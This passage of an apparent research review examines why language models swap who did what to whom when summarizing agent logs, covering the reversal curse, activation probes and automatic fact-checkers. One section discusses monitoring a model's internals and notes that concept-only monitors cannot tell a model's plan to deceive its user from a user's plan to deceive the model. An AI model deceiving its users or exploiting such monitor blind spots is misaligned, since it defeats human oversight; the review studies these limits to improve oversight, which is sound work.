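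| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude relied more on plausibility as the sentences became harder to follow. Reasoning removed most of that reliance, but Madhusudan and colleagues found that it also led to some odd failures. In one sentence, the grammar indicated that a teacher had read a mailman his rights, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that nobody had. DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly after nearly 3,500 tokens of circular reasoning, about six times as many as Claude needed.

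Besides having different doers, the implausible sentences used other nouns and some very unusual verbs (such as "echolocated"), which may explain part of the gap. Each extra clause also added a participant, so these scores can't separate the effect of deeper nesting from that of more participants. Summaries rarely nest more than one or two clauses, and at that depth even a model from early 2025 made few of these errors. The comparison with people is too small to be useful, since only three volunteers read each of eight sentences.

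A missing comma can cause misreadings even in sentences with much less nesting. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested models on sentences such as "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly," followed by "Did the boy wash the dog?" The boy washed himself, but a hasty reader thinks he washed the dog. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 78%. People often make this mistake too. Chat messages and hurried incident notes often leave out commas, so this error could easily reach a summary.

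There is less direct evidence about texts with many similar participants, such as agent logs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how nine models retrieve an item that the text has linked to another, such as the food a particular person likes. The models partly relied on position, in effect looking up "the third pair". This worked well near the beginning and end of the text but became unreliable in the middle, where mechanisms that depend on the items themselves rather than their order gave a clearer signal.

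If models process logs in the same way, events in the middle of a long list would be most at risk. Names that share a word, like build-agent and deploy-agent, might also weaken the mechanisms that depend on names. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied how similar the names were. The test proposed earlier, with two, four or ten actors, could check this by using similar names in one set of logs and distinct names in another.

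### Reading the roles from inside the model

If a summarizer represents the roles correctly internally but writes them incorrectly, software could detect the error by comparing the two. It would extract (build-agent, suspended, deploy-agent) from the model's activations as the model processed line 1, and raise an alarm if the summary then contained "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent."

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built something close to this for simpler facts. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," their method uses classifiers to find the names and jobs in the model's activity. It then compares them in 50 of the activity's 5,120 dimensions, where a name and its own job produce similar patterns. It matches each job to the name with the most similar pattern, which yields statements such as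 WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Each test passage contained six facts about two people. The method recovered all six in 97% of passages that followed a simple template, and in 55% after another model had rewritten the passages as short stories. The researchers then put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the simple passages. The model answered everything correctly for only 7% of these passages, down from 100% without the instruction, but the method still recovered all six facts in 98% of them.

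The model gave those answers because of an instruction, however, whereas a role inversion is usually an accident. In another of their tests, which is closer to an accidental inversion, the model read passages that stated the gender and job of two people. Some passages went against stereotype. The model's answers were biased towards the stereotype, and so were the facts recovered from its activity, though much less. So expectations can affect how a model links facts as well as how it reports them. If the expectation that monitors block AI agents has already reversed the event in the summarizer's internal record, that record will agree with the false summary and the software will raise no alarm.

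Feng and colleagues didn't test whether models represent who did what to whom, and their method already struggled to tell people apart in passages with three people. Dawlah and colleagues did test this, but their classifier barely worked for new participants. When they trained it on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, its accuracy fell to about 60% at the word for the participant. At the end of the sentence it fell to 28%, well below chance, which they attribute to how they set up the test. A safety team might therefore have to train a new classifier whenever it deployed AI agents with new names.

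The study focused mainly on a part of the model's activity called the workspace, which other researchers had proposed monitoring because software can translate it into words. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model's plan to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to trick the model, so a monitor that showed only the concepts couldn't tell the two apart. The roles were almost impossible to recover from the workspace, where the classifier scored 57% to 59%, slightly worse than on a random part of the activity of the same size.

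The workspace may still play some part in assigning roles. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the workspace's ten most active directions from Gemma-3-27B-IT at the word for the participant, the model's accuracy on roles dropped from 99% to 74%, while its recall of other facts about the participants held up. They found no such specific damage in the other two models. They also tried to change the roles by adjusting the workspace, but the results were inconclusive because the adjustments failed a check of their strength in all three models.

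For now, reading a model's internals is more useful for finding out why inversions happen than for catching them in daily use. It also requires access to those internals, which customers of the leading AI companies don't normally have. Where a log has separate fields for the actor and the target, software can check the summary against them directly, without a classifier to recover the roles. Chat messages, free-text notes and agents' descriptions of one another's actions are harder to check, and nobody has yet shown that the internal methods work on them.

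## What the reversal curse explains and what it does not

The reversal curse is the best-known case of language models struggling with the direction of a relation, but it probably explains few role inversions in summaries. It is a failure of memory, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. A summarizer normally has the log in its prompt and doesn't have to remember it, just as the model in most of the tests so far could read the sentence it had to answer questions about.

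The curse also produces a different kind of error from an inversion, a failure of recall. If a model has learned that build-agent suspended deploy-agent, the curse might stop it from recalling who suspended deploy-agent. But the model won't necessarily assert that deploy-agent suspended build-agent.

### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities so that the models couldn't already know about them. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 (trained it further) on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

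The researchers then asked about each fact in both orders. In a separate test, they put the sentence in the prompt of a model that hadn't trained on it. These are the shares of questions that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly:

| Order of the sentence | Same order, from memory | Reverse order, from memory | Reverse order, sentence in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
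| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given only the description, it rated the correct name no more likely than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and more than ten times as much training data didn't help the smallest model.

A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative, because they didn't know what data GPT-4 was trained on and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But Meta's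 Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The third experiment taught Llama-1 models how to answer certain questions. The models later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instructions had the form "Answer this question with this answer", but less than 7% of the time when the instructions put the answer before the question.

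### Why learning one direction doesn't teach the other

Most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Training on "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent" therefore raises the probability of "deploy-agent" after "build-agent suspended". But answering "Who suspended deploy-agent?" means predicting "build-agent" after a mention of deploy-agent, which the training sentence never required the model to do.

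Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also be useful, but each adjustment serves only to improve the prediction the model has just made.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the asymmetry in a single-layer model. One number measures how strongly seeing A supports writing B, and a separate number measures how strongly seeing B supports writing A. Training on "A is B" increases the first number but does not change the second. According to an earlier proof that the paper summarizes, the probability of the forward answer approaches 100% in such a model, while the reverse answer never becomes more likely than a random guess.

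Masked diffusion models instead learn by filling in words blanked out at random, using the text on both sides. Learning to fill in A in "___ is B" strengthens *w*(B→A). The support that B gives to A is α × *w*(B→A), where α is how strongly the blank attends to B. Reversing the sentence changes α, because the words are in different positions, but *w*(B→A) stays the same. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores underlying α in the two orders tend to rise and fall together, so the model can use what it learned from the original sentence to answer the reversed question.

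This fits an older comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), in which GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions and Llama answered none. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which models that process text in both directions still failed on some reversals. Most models that write summaries today generate text from left to right, so the curse is still relevant to what they learned in training.

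### When the fact is in the prompt

With the sentence in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, correctly answered at least 96.67% of the reversed questions. This is the main reason to think the curse doesn't explain errors in summaries.

Still, the test was easy. Each fact contained one name and one description, and the prompt included three worked examples. To say who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model only had to copy the name from the sentence. It never had to choose between two participants who could each be the answer, as it would with build-agent and deploy-agent.

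In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole set of celebrity sentences at once. This made the task harder because the model had to match each description to the right name among many. It scored almost perfectly on the reversed questions, whereas a version fine-tuned on the same sentences scored close to zero.

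Another of their tests is more like a role inversion. After reading that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Both options contain the right names, but the wrong one reverses the relation. The model still did better with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but the gap was smaller than in the celebrity test. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the nonsense words made a long prompt harder to reason about.

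They also found that models had more trouble with longer prompts, so they supplied only about an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets. Models that summarize long logs may have the same trouble.

More recently, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) found a similar result with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fine-tuning alone didn't teach the model to reverse facts about the celebrities, even with 16 attempts at each question. Training it to reason before answering helped somewhat. In one successful case, asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled one celebrity after another and checked each description. This avoids the reversal curse because each check runs from name to description, the direction the model had learned. But it works only if the model recalls both the right name and the correct description.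 The reasoning model still did much worse than one with the facts in its prompt.

### Small models that fail with the fact in front of them

In one apparent exception, *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, December 2025) reported a reversal bias in small models that had the fact in their prompt. A typical test gave the model "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is" and compared the probabilities of the two names as the next word.

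Several models with GPT-2's design, trained on between 12 and 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, gave "John" a higher probability than "Michael". So did the original GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. Mistral 7B, a larger and newer model, correctly gave "Michael" the higher probability.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland tested an alternative design that stores a compact representation of each sentence and consults it while writing the next one. This design made "John" about 12 times as likely as "Michael" when trained on the least text, and about three times as likely when trained on the most. The lower ratio was better than the GPT-2 design's, but the wrong name was still more likely.

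The result shows that some models get a fact wrong even when it is in the prompt. This fits Denning and colleagues' finding that roles had little influence on the overall activity of small models. But the wrong answer here, "The father of John is John", seems to come from copying the name that ended the previous sentence, and readers would spot it at once. A role inversion would be "The father of Michael is John", but the test didn't ask about Michael's father.

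The father-son results probably differ from Berglund and colleagues' near-perfect scores because of the tests as well as the models. The Berglund prompts had worked examples and only one name in each fact, while the father-son prompts had no examples and two competing names.

Small models can learn to reverse a relationship stated in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with unfamiliar names in place of the letters. It completed 6% of them correctly. They then trained it further on made-up facts about families, friends and jobs. With 30,000 sets of facts it was still below 40%, but with 50,000 it reached about 99%. The names in the test were new, so the model hadn't memorized the answers. A modern summarizer has seen far more text about fathers and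 sons than GPT-2 had, so it has probably learned this already.

### Word order or the meaning of "father"

In their January study, Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what causes the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is the father of B" might fail to name B's father because it hasn't learned how "father" and "son" are related, or because it has learned this but still can't produce A when given B.

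To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts, so they controlled everything the models saw. Some relations came in inverse pairs, such as father and son, and others were symmetric, such as friend (if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A). The models saw each test fact in only one direction during training.

After learning "A is the father of B", the models could answer "Who is the son of A?", and with suitable training they got more than 95% of such questions right. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", although it uses the same relation word as the training sentence. The models could evidently infer "son" from "father" but had trouble when the question started from B.

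A second check used friendship, which is symmetric. Reversing "A is a friend of B" doesn't require a new word, so a model that only lacked knowledge of inverses should have managed it. The models did about as badly on reversed questions about symmetric relations as on inverse ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the curse comes mainly from word order. For facts about jobs, where the training text included both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef", the gap between the two directions almost disappeared.

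This explanation is convincing for the models trained in the paper, but the paper doesn't test whether the same gap between directions appears in models already trained on ordinary text. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

Suppose a model has memorized "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent". If it follows the same pattern, it could answer "Who was suspended by build-agent?", even though that question is in the passive voice, because the question includes build-agent. It would struggle with "Who suspended deploy-agent?", the question an investigator who starts from the damage is more likely to ask.

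### Attempts at a cure

The most direct fix is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but chosen phrases, such as names, kept intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that they may never appear in the other order.

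To improve a model's memory, Lampinen and colleagues put the training sentences in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. The fine-tuned model then answered reversed questions about celebrities almost as well as one with the facts in its prompt. But when Chaudhry and colleagues tried a similar method, it didn't help with a second set of facts for which no extra sentences were generated.

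In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (February 2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues looked for a way to fix the reversal curse without putting the reversed facts in the training data. They added an "identity bridge", meaning sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and proved that these sentences change what a one-layer model learns. Training tends to settle on the simplest set of weights that fits the data. With the bridge included, the simplest set under their assumptions also contains the links from B back to A.

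They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented married couples. When the model learned only who each woman's husband was, it could name none of the men's wives. With the bridge, it named about half of the wives.

That success depended heavily on the wording. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, and the model often learned to repeat the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. The method worked with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", along with several repetitions of the original fact. This comes close to stating the reversed fact, with "Alice's husband" standing in for Bob. The model also did worse with longer names, getting almost every answer right when the names were single-token numbers but only about 10% when they were three tokens long. Names such as deploy-agent usually take more than one token, so the method might do little for them.

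Even a model that answers in both directions may not have stored the fact in one form that it can use either way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined this in April with BERT and Gemma 3 4B, which reads only from left to right. They hid parts of the training sentences and had the models restore them. For Gemma, they put the sentence with gaps first and the complete sentence after it.

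BERT then correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities, and Gemma answered 45.0%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so that the models never had to predict it from the description. The models therefore needed practice at predicting the name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. If a model stored the fact once and used it in both directions, the two patterns should be close together, but they were far apart. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognize the change in activity from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish this change from the change between two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly mistook this change for the change between two facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models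 probably stored each direction separately, though the classifier could have missed a more complex connection.

Separate storage matters when someone corrects a model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier work in which editing a fact in one direction could leave the other direction unchanged. Suppose a model has learned that build-agent reports to Rao, and its developers then edit the fact to name a different engineer. When asked whom build-agent reports to, the model might name the new engineer, but when asked who reports to Rao, it might still list build-agent.

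### Where the curse could affect a summary

The reversal curse matters when a summary draws on what the model learned in training as well as on the log. This could happen if an organization fine-tuned the model on reports of past incidents. If the model had learned "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent" and a reviewer asked whether anything had suspended deploy-agent before, the model might fail to recall build-agent and name another party.

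That guess might not be random. Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model always favoured names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question. In reports of the form "X suspended Y", those names are the suspended parties. A model with the same habit could therefore report that a party which was often suspended had done the suspending. But real reports often describe an event several times in different ways, and most AI agents would appear as both X and Y, so the effect would probably be weaker than in these experiments.

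Background facts are a more likely source of errors. A log might say only that deploy-agent asked its supervisor for help. If the summarizer has no organization chart in its prompt, it may supply a name from memory. It may have learned "Rao supervises deploy-agent" but be unable to recall Rao when given deploy-agent. Naming the wrong engineer would be a one-sided role error, because deploy-agent did ask for help. With the chart in the prompt, the summarizer could read the name instead of recalling it, which models do much better.

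Relations with distinct inverse words, such as "supervises" and "reports to", can also cause confusion when everything is in the prompt. "Rao supervises deploy-agent" and "Deploy-agent reports to Rao" mean the same thing, so a summarizer that swaps the names has to change the verb too. If it writes "Deploy-agent supervises Rao", it has inverted the relation.

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on such pairs. In one example, the sentence mentions "Niels Bohr and his son Aage", and the model must choose the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr from "child", "father" and an unrelated option. The models generally did poorly, and some did much better in one direction than the other.

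However, some of the low scores may come from the answer key. It gives "child", presumably because Aage is the child. But under the definition supplied with some of the questions, "child" means the first person has the second as a child, which would make "father" correct. Without the definitions, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3 out of 100 in both directions on one of the two datasets. Guessing would have scored far higher, so these models were probably using the labels the other way round.

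Logs can contain the same ambiguity. An entry that reads "deploy-agent, supervisor, Rao" could mean that deploy-agent is Rao's supervisor or that Rao is deploy-agent's. Explaining the format in the prompt should help, but it hasn't always been enough. Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, told models that "(x, has part, y)" meant that y had a part called x, the opposite of the usual reading. GPT-4 did worse than random guessing, apparently because it kept to the usual meaning. Current models probably follow such definitions better, but a log that lists the target before the actor still requires the summarizer to override its usual reading. A field called "supervised_by" would be safer than one called "supervisor" because it shows who supervises whom.

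## Whether automatic checkers catch inversions

Automatic checkers catch some role inversions, but many of the older ones can barely tell "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent" from "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent." Language models used as checkers do much better. In a recent test on court decisions, seven of them rejected about 86% of the claims that credited a ruling to the wrong side of the court. But if inversions are rare, even a checker this good will mostly flag correct sentences.

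### Counting shared words

The simplest checkers count the words that a summary shares with its source, so they can score a false sentence above a faithful one. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is the clearest example. If each AI agent's name counts as one word, the inverted sentence "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent" scores 3 out of 3 against line 1 of the example log, because it only reorders the words. The faithful sentence "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent" scores 3 out of 5, because "was" and "by" don't appear in line 1.

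ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, so it partly accounts for word order. Compared with line 1 alone, the inverted sentence and the faithful passive both score zero. But checkers normally compare a summary with the whole source, and line 4 of the log contains "deploy-agent suspended". One of the inverted sentence's two pairs therefore matches the log, while none of the faithful passive's four do.

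### Comparing overall meaning

A checker can instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. These should, in principle, match sentences that say the same thing in different words, such as active and passive versions. But the checker may still miss swapped roles, since the internal activity of the four language models Denning and colleagues studied was more similar for role-swapped sentences than for paraphrases.

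Models built for embedding do better. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 of them. Software converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, swapped two parts of the graph and turned it back into text, so that "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake." A model passed if it rated the original as closer to a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the swapped version. The models failed on about 21% of the swaps.

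The failure rate for role inversions alone could be higher or lower, because the software could swap any two parts of the graph, not only the doer and the target. Li and colleagues also kept only the altered sentences that another model had confidently labelled as contradicting the original. The test therefore excluded any swaps that this model missed, and those may also be the hardest for embedding models to detect.

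Software often compares the similarity score with a fixed cutoff. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited such a check in an AI agent system. The check was supposed to raise an alarm if rewriting an instruction changed its meaning, but it caught none of the 56 rewrites that did. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96 out of 1, while the alarm required a score below 0.60.

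Frias explains that reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while rewording it faithfully changes most of the words, so the score mostly measures wording. Role inversion is the extreme case, because it can keep all the same words. The audit was small and didn't include swapped roles. The two best embedding models were fairly good at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared equally many words with the original. But summaries aren't matched for shared words, and even for the better models the best cutoff depended heavily on how many words the two texts shared.

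Some systems also use similarity scores to delete near-duplicate documents before summarization, which can remove evidence. In Frias's tests, when two near-duplicates disagreed, one such filter dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time. Suppose build-agent and deploy-agent each file a report accusing the other of the suspension. The filter might delete one of the reports, and the summarizer would get no sign of the dispute.

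### Asking whether the source implies the summary

An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another. A checker's task is nearly the same, so many checkers include an entailment model. Two tests from 2019 showed that the entailment models of that time handled swapped participants badly.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built an entailment test called HANS from pairs of sentences in which the second uses only words from the first. One kind of pair swaps the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible in either order. BERT, then one of the best models available, scored 84% on a standard entailment test but 0% on the swapped sentences, because it classified every one as following from the original.

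The training data explains most of this. In 2,158 of its roughly 393,000 sentence pairs, the first sentence contained all the words of the second and implied it. In only 261 did the first contain all the words of the second without implying it, and about half of those included a "not" that signaled the answer. A model could therefore do very well in training by accepting any sentence whose words all appeared in the source. BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, but its entailment training rarely required it to.

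McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples built like the ones in HANS to BERT's training data, and BERT did very well on the test. But when they left out the examples in which a passive sentence implies its active version, BERT got every test example of that kind wrong. It had apparently learned from the remaining examples that passive sentences never imply active ones. A checker that had learned the same rule would raise a false alarm if a summary correctly turned the log entry "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent" into "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent."

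The other test, PAWS, measures whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made many of its pairs by swapping words of the same type, such as the names in "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched." BERT, trained to recognize paraphrases among ordinary Quora questions, scored 90.5% on those questions but 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of these pairs were paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that accepted every pair. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its score on them to 85%.

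Many PAWS pairs swap adjectives or places instead of people, so the 85% doesn't measure accuracy on role swaps alone. The score also may not carry over to other kinds of text. Another model trained on swapped Quora questions did much worse on swapped Wikipedia sentences than one trained on Wikipedia. A checker trained on swaps in news articles may likewise need examples from logs.

### Training a checker on swapped roles

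Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFACT*, applied the same idea to summaries. They converted sentences from human-written summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles into Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs that link each verb to its participants. The links have PropBank-style labels, usually ARG0 for the doer and ARG1 for the target. To create a false summary with a role inversion, they picked a verb at random and swapped its ARG0 and ARG1 labels. Another model then turned the altered graph back into a sentence.

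They introduced other errors in similar ways, such as changing a date or reversing a cause and its effect. After filtering, they had 13,834 training examples, half of them false. About a third of the false ones had entity errors, a category that includes role swaps as well as replaced names and numbers. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to tell the true summaries from the false ones.

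The finished checker had a balanced accuracy of 72% on other models' summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 64% on their XSum summaries, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 70% and 66%. Qiu and colleagues don't report a separate score for role swaps. When they removed all entity errors from the training data, the checker's scores fell only to 71% and 62%, which is within the margin of error. So there's no clear evidence that training on swapped roles made this checker better at catching them.

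The filter may be partly responsible. It discarded altered sentences that an entailment model classified as still following from the original. This makes sense in general, because some alterations don't change the meaning, and filtering raised the average score from 61% to 68%. But an entailment model that misses swaps, as BERT did, would discard the swapped sentences this checker needed. RoBERTa did the filtering here too, and it is a stronger model than BERT, so it may have discarded fewer of them.

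A random swap in a news story can also produce nonsense, such as a vaccine approving the FDA. A checker can learn to reject such sentences without reading the source, but that wouldn't help when either of two AI agents could have suspended the other. *AMRFACT*'s method would probably suit logs better if the training swaps came only from events where either party could have been the one acting.

Newer work generates the false sentences with a language model instead of by editing graphs. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) instructs the model to make five types of error. For one type, the model identifies the subject, verb and object of the main clause, then changes the verb or the object but not the subject. This can produce a one-sided role error but not an inversion.

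### Comparing role tuples

Semantic role labelling seems better suited to catching inversions, because it records the doer and the target in separate fields of a tuple. SRLScore, the checker described in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, converts the source and the summary into these tuples and compares them field by field. It ignores any field that the summary statement leaves empty.

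For a summary tuple *f* and a source tuple *g*, the score is

S(*f*, *g*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · sim(*f*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ

where both sums run over the fields that *f* fills, *w*ᵢ is the weight of field *i*, and sim is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. By default all the weights are equal, so a statement with a doer, an action and a target gets a third of a point for each. SRLScore then takes the best match for each summary tuple and averages the results:

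SRLScore = (1/*N*) Σ max S(*f*, *g*)

Here *N* is the number of tuples in the summary, the sum runs over those tuples, and the maximum runs over all tuples in the source.

The inverted sentence gives the tuple (deploy-agent, suspended, build-agent). With exact matching, it compares with the four events in the log like this:

| Source event | Same doer | Same action | Same target | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
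| 1. build-agent suspended deploy-agent | no | yes | no | 1/3 |
| 2. deploy-agent asked Rao for help | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| 3. Rao reinstated deploy-agent | no | no | no | 0 |
| 4. deploy-agent suspended test-agent | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |

The sentence is a false report of event 1 and scores only 1/3 against it. But SRLScore uses the best match, which is event 4, so the sentence gets 2/3. "Rao suspended deploy-agent", which has only one participant wrong, gets the same score. If the other three statements in the summary are correct, the whole summary scores (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.92. In a summary of 50 events, a single inversion with the same score would leave the total above 0.99.

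People judge such errors much more harshly than automatic checkers do. One summary in the SRLScore tests reported the retirement of the cricketer James Tremlett, but the article was about Chris Tremlett. Human raters gave the summary 0, and SRLScore gave it 0.87.

Looser matching makes inversions in logs harder to catch. SRLScore can also give partial credit for shared words within a field. If the software splits names at the hyphen, "build-agent" and "test-agent" are a half match because both contain "agent". The inverted sentence then scores (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 against event 4, or about 0.83. On two of the three test datasets, this looser version agreed with human ratings better than exact matching did, presumably because news summaries often refer to the same person in different ways. In a log, however, names that differ slightly usually belong to different AI agents.

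A checker could avoid the best-match problem by comparing each statement only with the event it describes. The inverted sentence would then score 1/3, and the checker could flag it specifically as an inversion because the doer and target are swapped between the summary and the source. Finding the right event is easy if each statement cites a line number or a time. Otherwise, the checker could look for a source event with the same action and the same two participants in either order. Only event 1 fits "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent", and comparing the roles would show that they are swapped.

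This second method has limits. "Rao suspended deploy-agent" matches no event in the log, so the checker could report only that the log doesn't support it. If deploy-agent had suspended build-agent on another day, the inverted sentence would match that event, and the checker would need a line number or a time to detect that the summary was wrong about today.

SRLScore's agreement with human ratings varies a lot between datasets. With exact matching, the correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.61 for one set of CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, 0.37 for another and 0.14 for XSum. The best results with any type of matching were 0.67, 0.43 and 0.20, about as good as those of rival checkers. But these correlations cover every kind of error, so a high one wouldn't prove that SRLScore catches swaps.

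Pronouns are a problem for this method too. SRLScore can optionally replace them with names, but in one test this raised the average processing time from about 2 seconds per summary to 19. The replacement improved accuracy only on XSum.

### Pairs that differ by a single error

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve checkers on summaries with one deliberate error each. Crowd workers introduced the errors into human-written summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with as small an edit as possible, which produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. Since the two summaries in a pair are otherwise the same, length and style can't explain a difference in their scores.

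The researchers measured two things. Consistency is how often the checker gave the faulty summary a lower score than its faithful twin. The other measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a faithful summary scores higher than a faulty one when both come from anywhere in the dataset, and guessing would give 50%. These are the results for six of the checkers on three types of error, with consistency first and ROC AUC second:

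| Checker | What it relies on | Wrong participant, from the article | Wrong participant, not in the article | Wrong pronoun or reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-2 | shared word pairs | 66% / 53% | 86% / 55% | 73% / 53% |
| BERTScore | embeddings of single words | 81% / 56% | 89% / 57% | 83% / 55% |
| FactCC | entailment | 62% / 63% | 59% / 57% | 65% / 58% |
| DAE | entailment, link by link | 88% / 70% | 94% / 68% | 87% / 61% |
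| QAFactEval | questions and answers | 91% / 78% | 90% / 78% | 70% / 58% |
| BARTScore | how likely a model is to write the summary | 93% / 64% | 97% / 64% | 87% / 60% |

A role inversion would fall in the first of the three error columns, because both names come from the source. But that column also includes wrong numbers, and workers had to make the smallest possible edit, so they probably replaced one name more often than they swapped two. Most of the checkers in the table ranked pairs correctly less often for errors in this column than for errors that introduced a new name.

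BARTScore ranked the faithful summary above the false one in 93% of pairs, but it was right only 64% of the time when it judged a summary on its own. The lower figure matters more for oversight, because a reviewer has one summary and no faithful version to compare it with. Scores apparently vary more from one article to another than between a true and a false summary of the same article, so no cutoff separates true summaries from false ones well.

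QAFactEval did best on this measure, and its method looks well suited to inversions. It generates questions from the summary and tries to answer them from the source. From "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent", it might generate "Who suspended build-agent?", which has no answer in the log, or "Whom did deploy-agent suspend?", whose answer in the log is test-agent. Either result would expose the error. QAFactEval was much weaker on wrong pronouns, which are probably a more common way for modern summarizers to mislead readers about who acted.

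### Language models as judges

Today the usual checker is a general-purpose language model that gets the source, the summary and instructions to find errors. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven such judges on PARCEL, a set of 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's Court of Appeals. Each model read the full decision and labelled the claim as supported, refuted or not found in the text. The researchers had created the refuted claims by changing true ones in four ways:

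| Change to the claim | Average accuracy | Range over seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority swap: credits the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% | 77–98% |
| Distractor swap: replaces a name with another from the same decision | 91% | 80–98% |
| Logic reversal: turns "affirmed" into "reversed", for example | 96% | 91–99% |
| Scope contradiction: changes a condition, such as "if" to "regardless of" | 97% | 93–100% |

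None of these changes is a role inversion, though an authority swap is closest to speaker misattribution and a distractor swap resembles a one-sided role error. The two changes that involved who said or did something were the hardest to catch, but the judges still caught many of them. GLM-4.7 caught 98% of the authority swaps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b caught 77%. None of the seven judges was among the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

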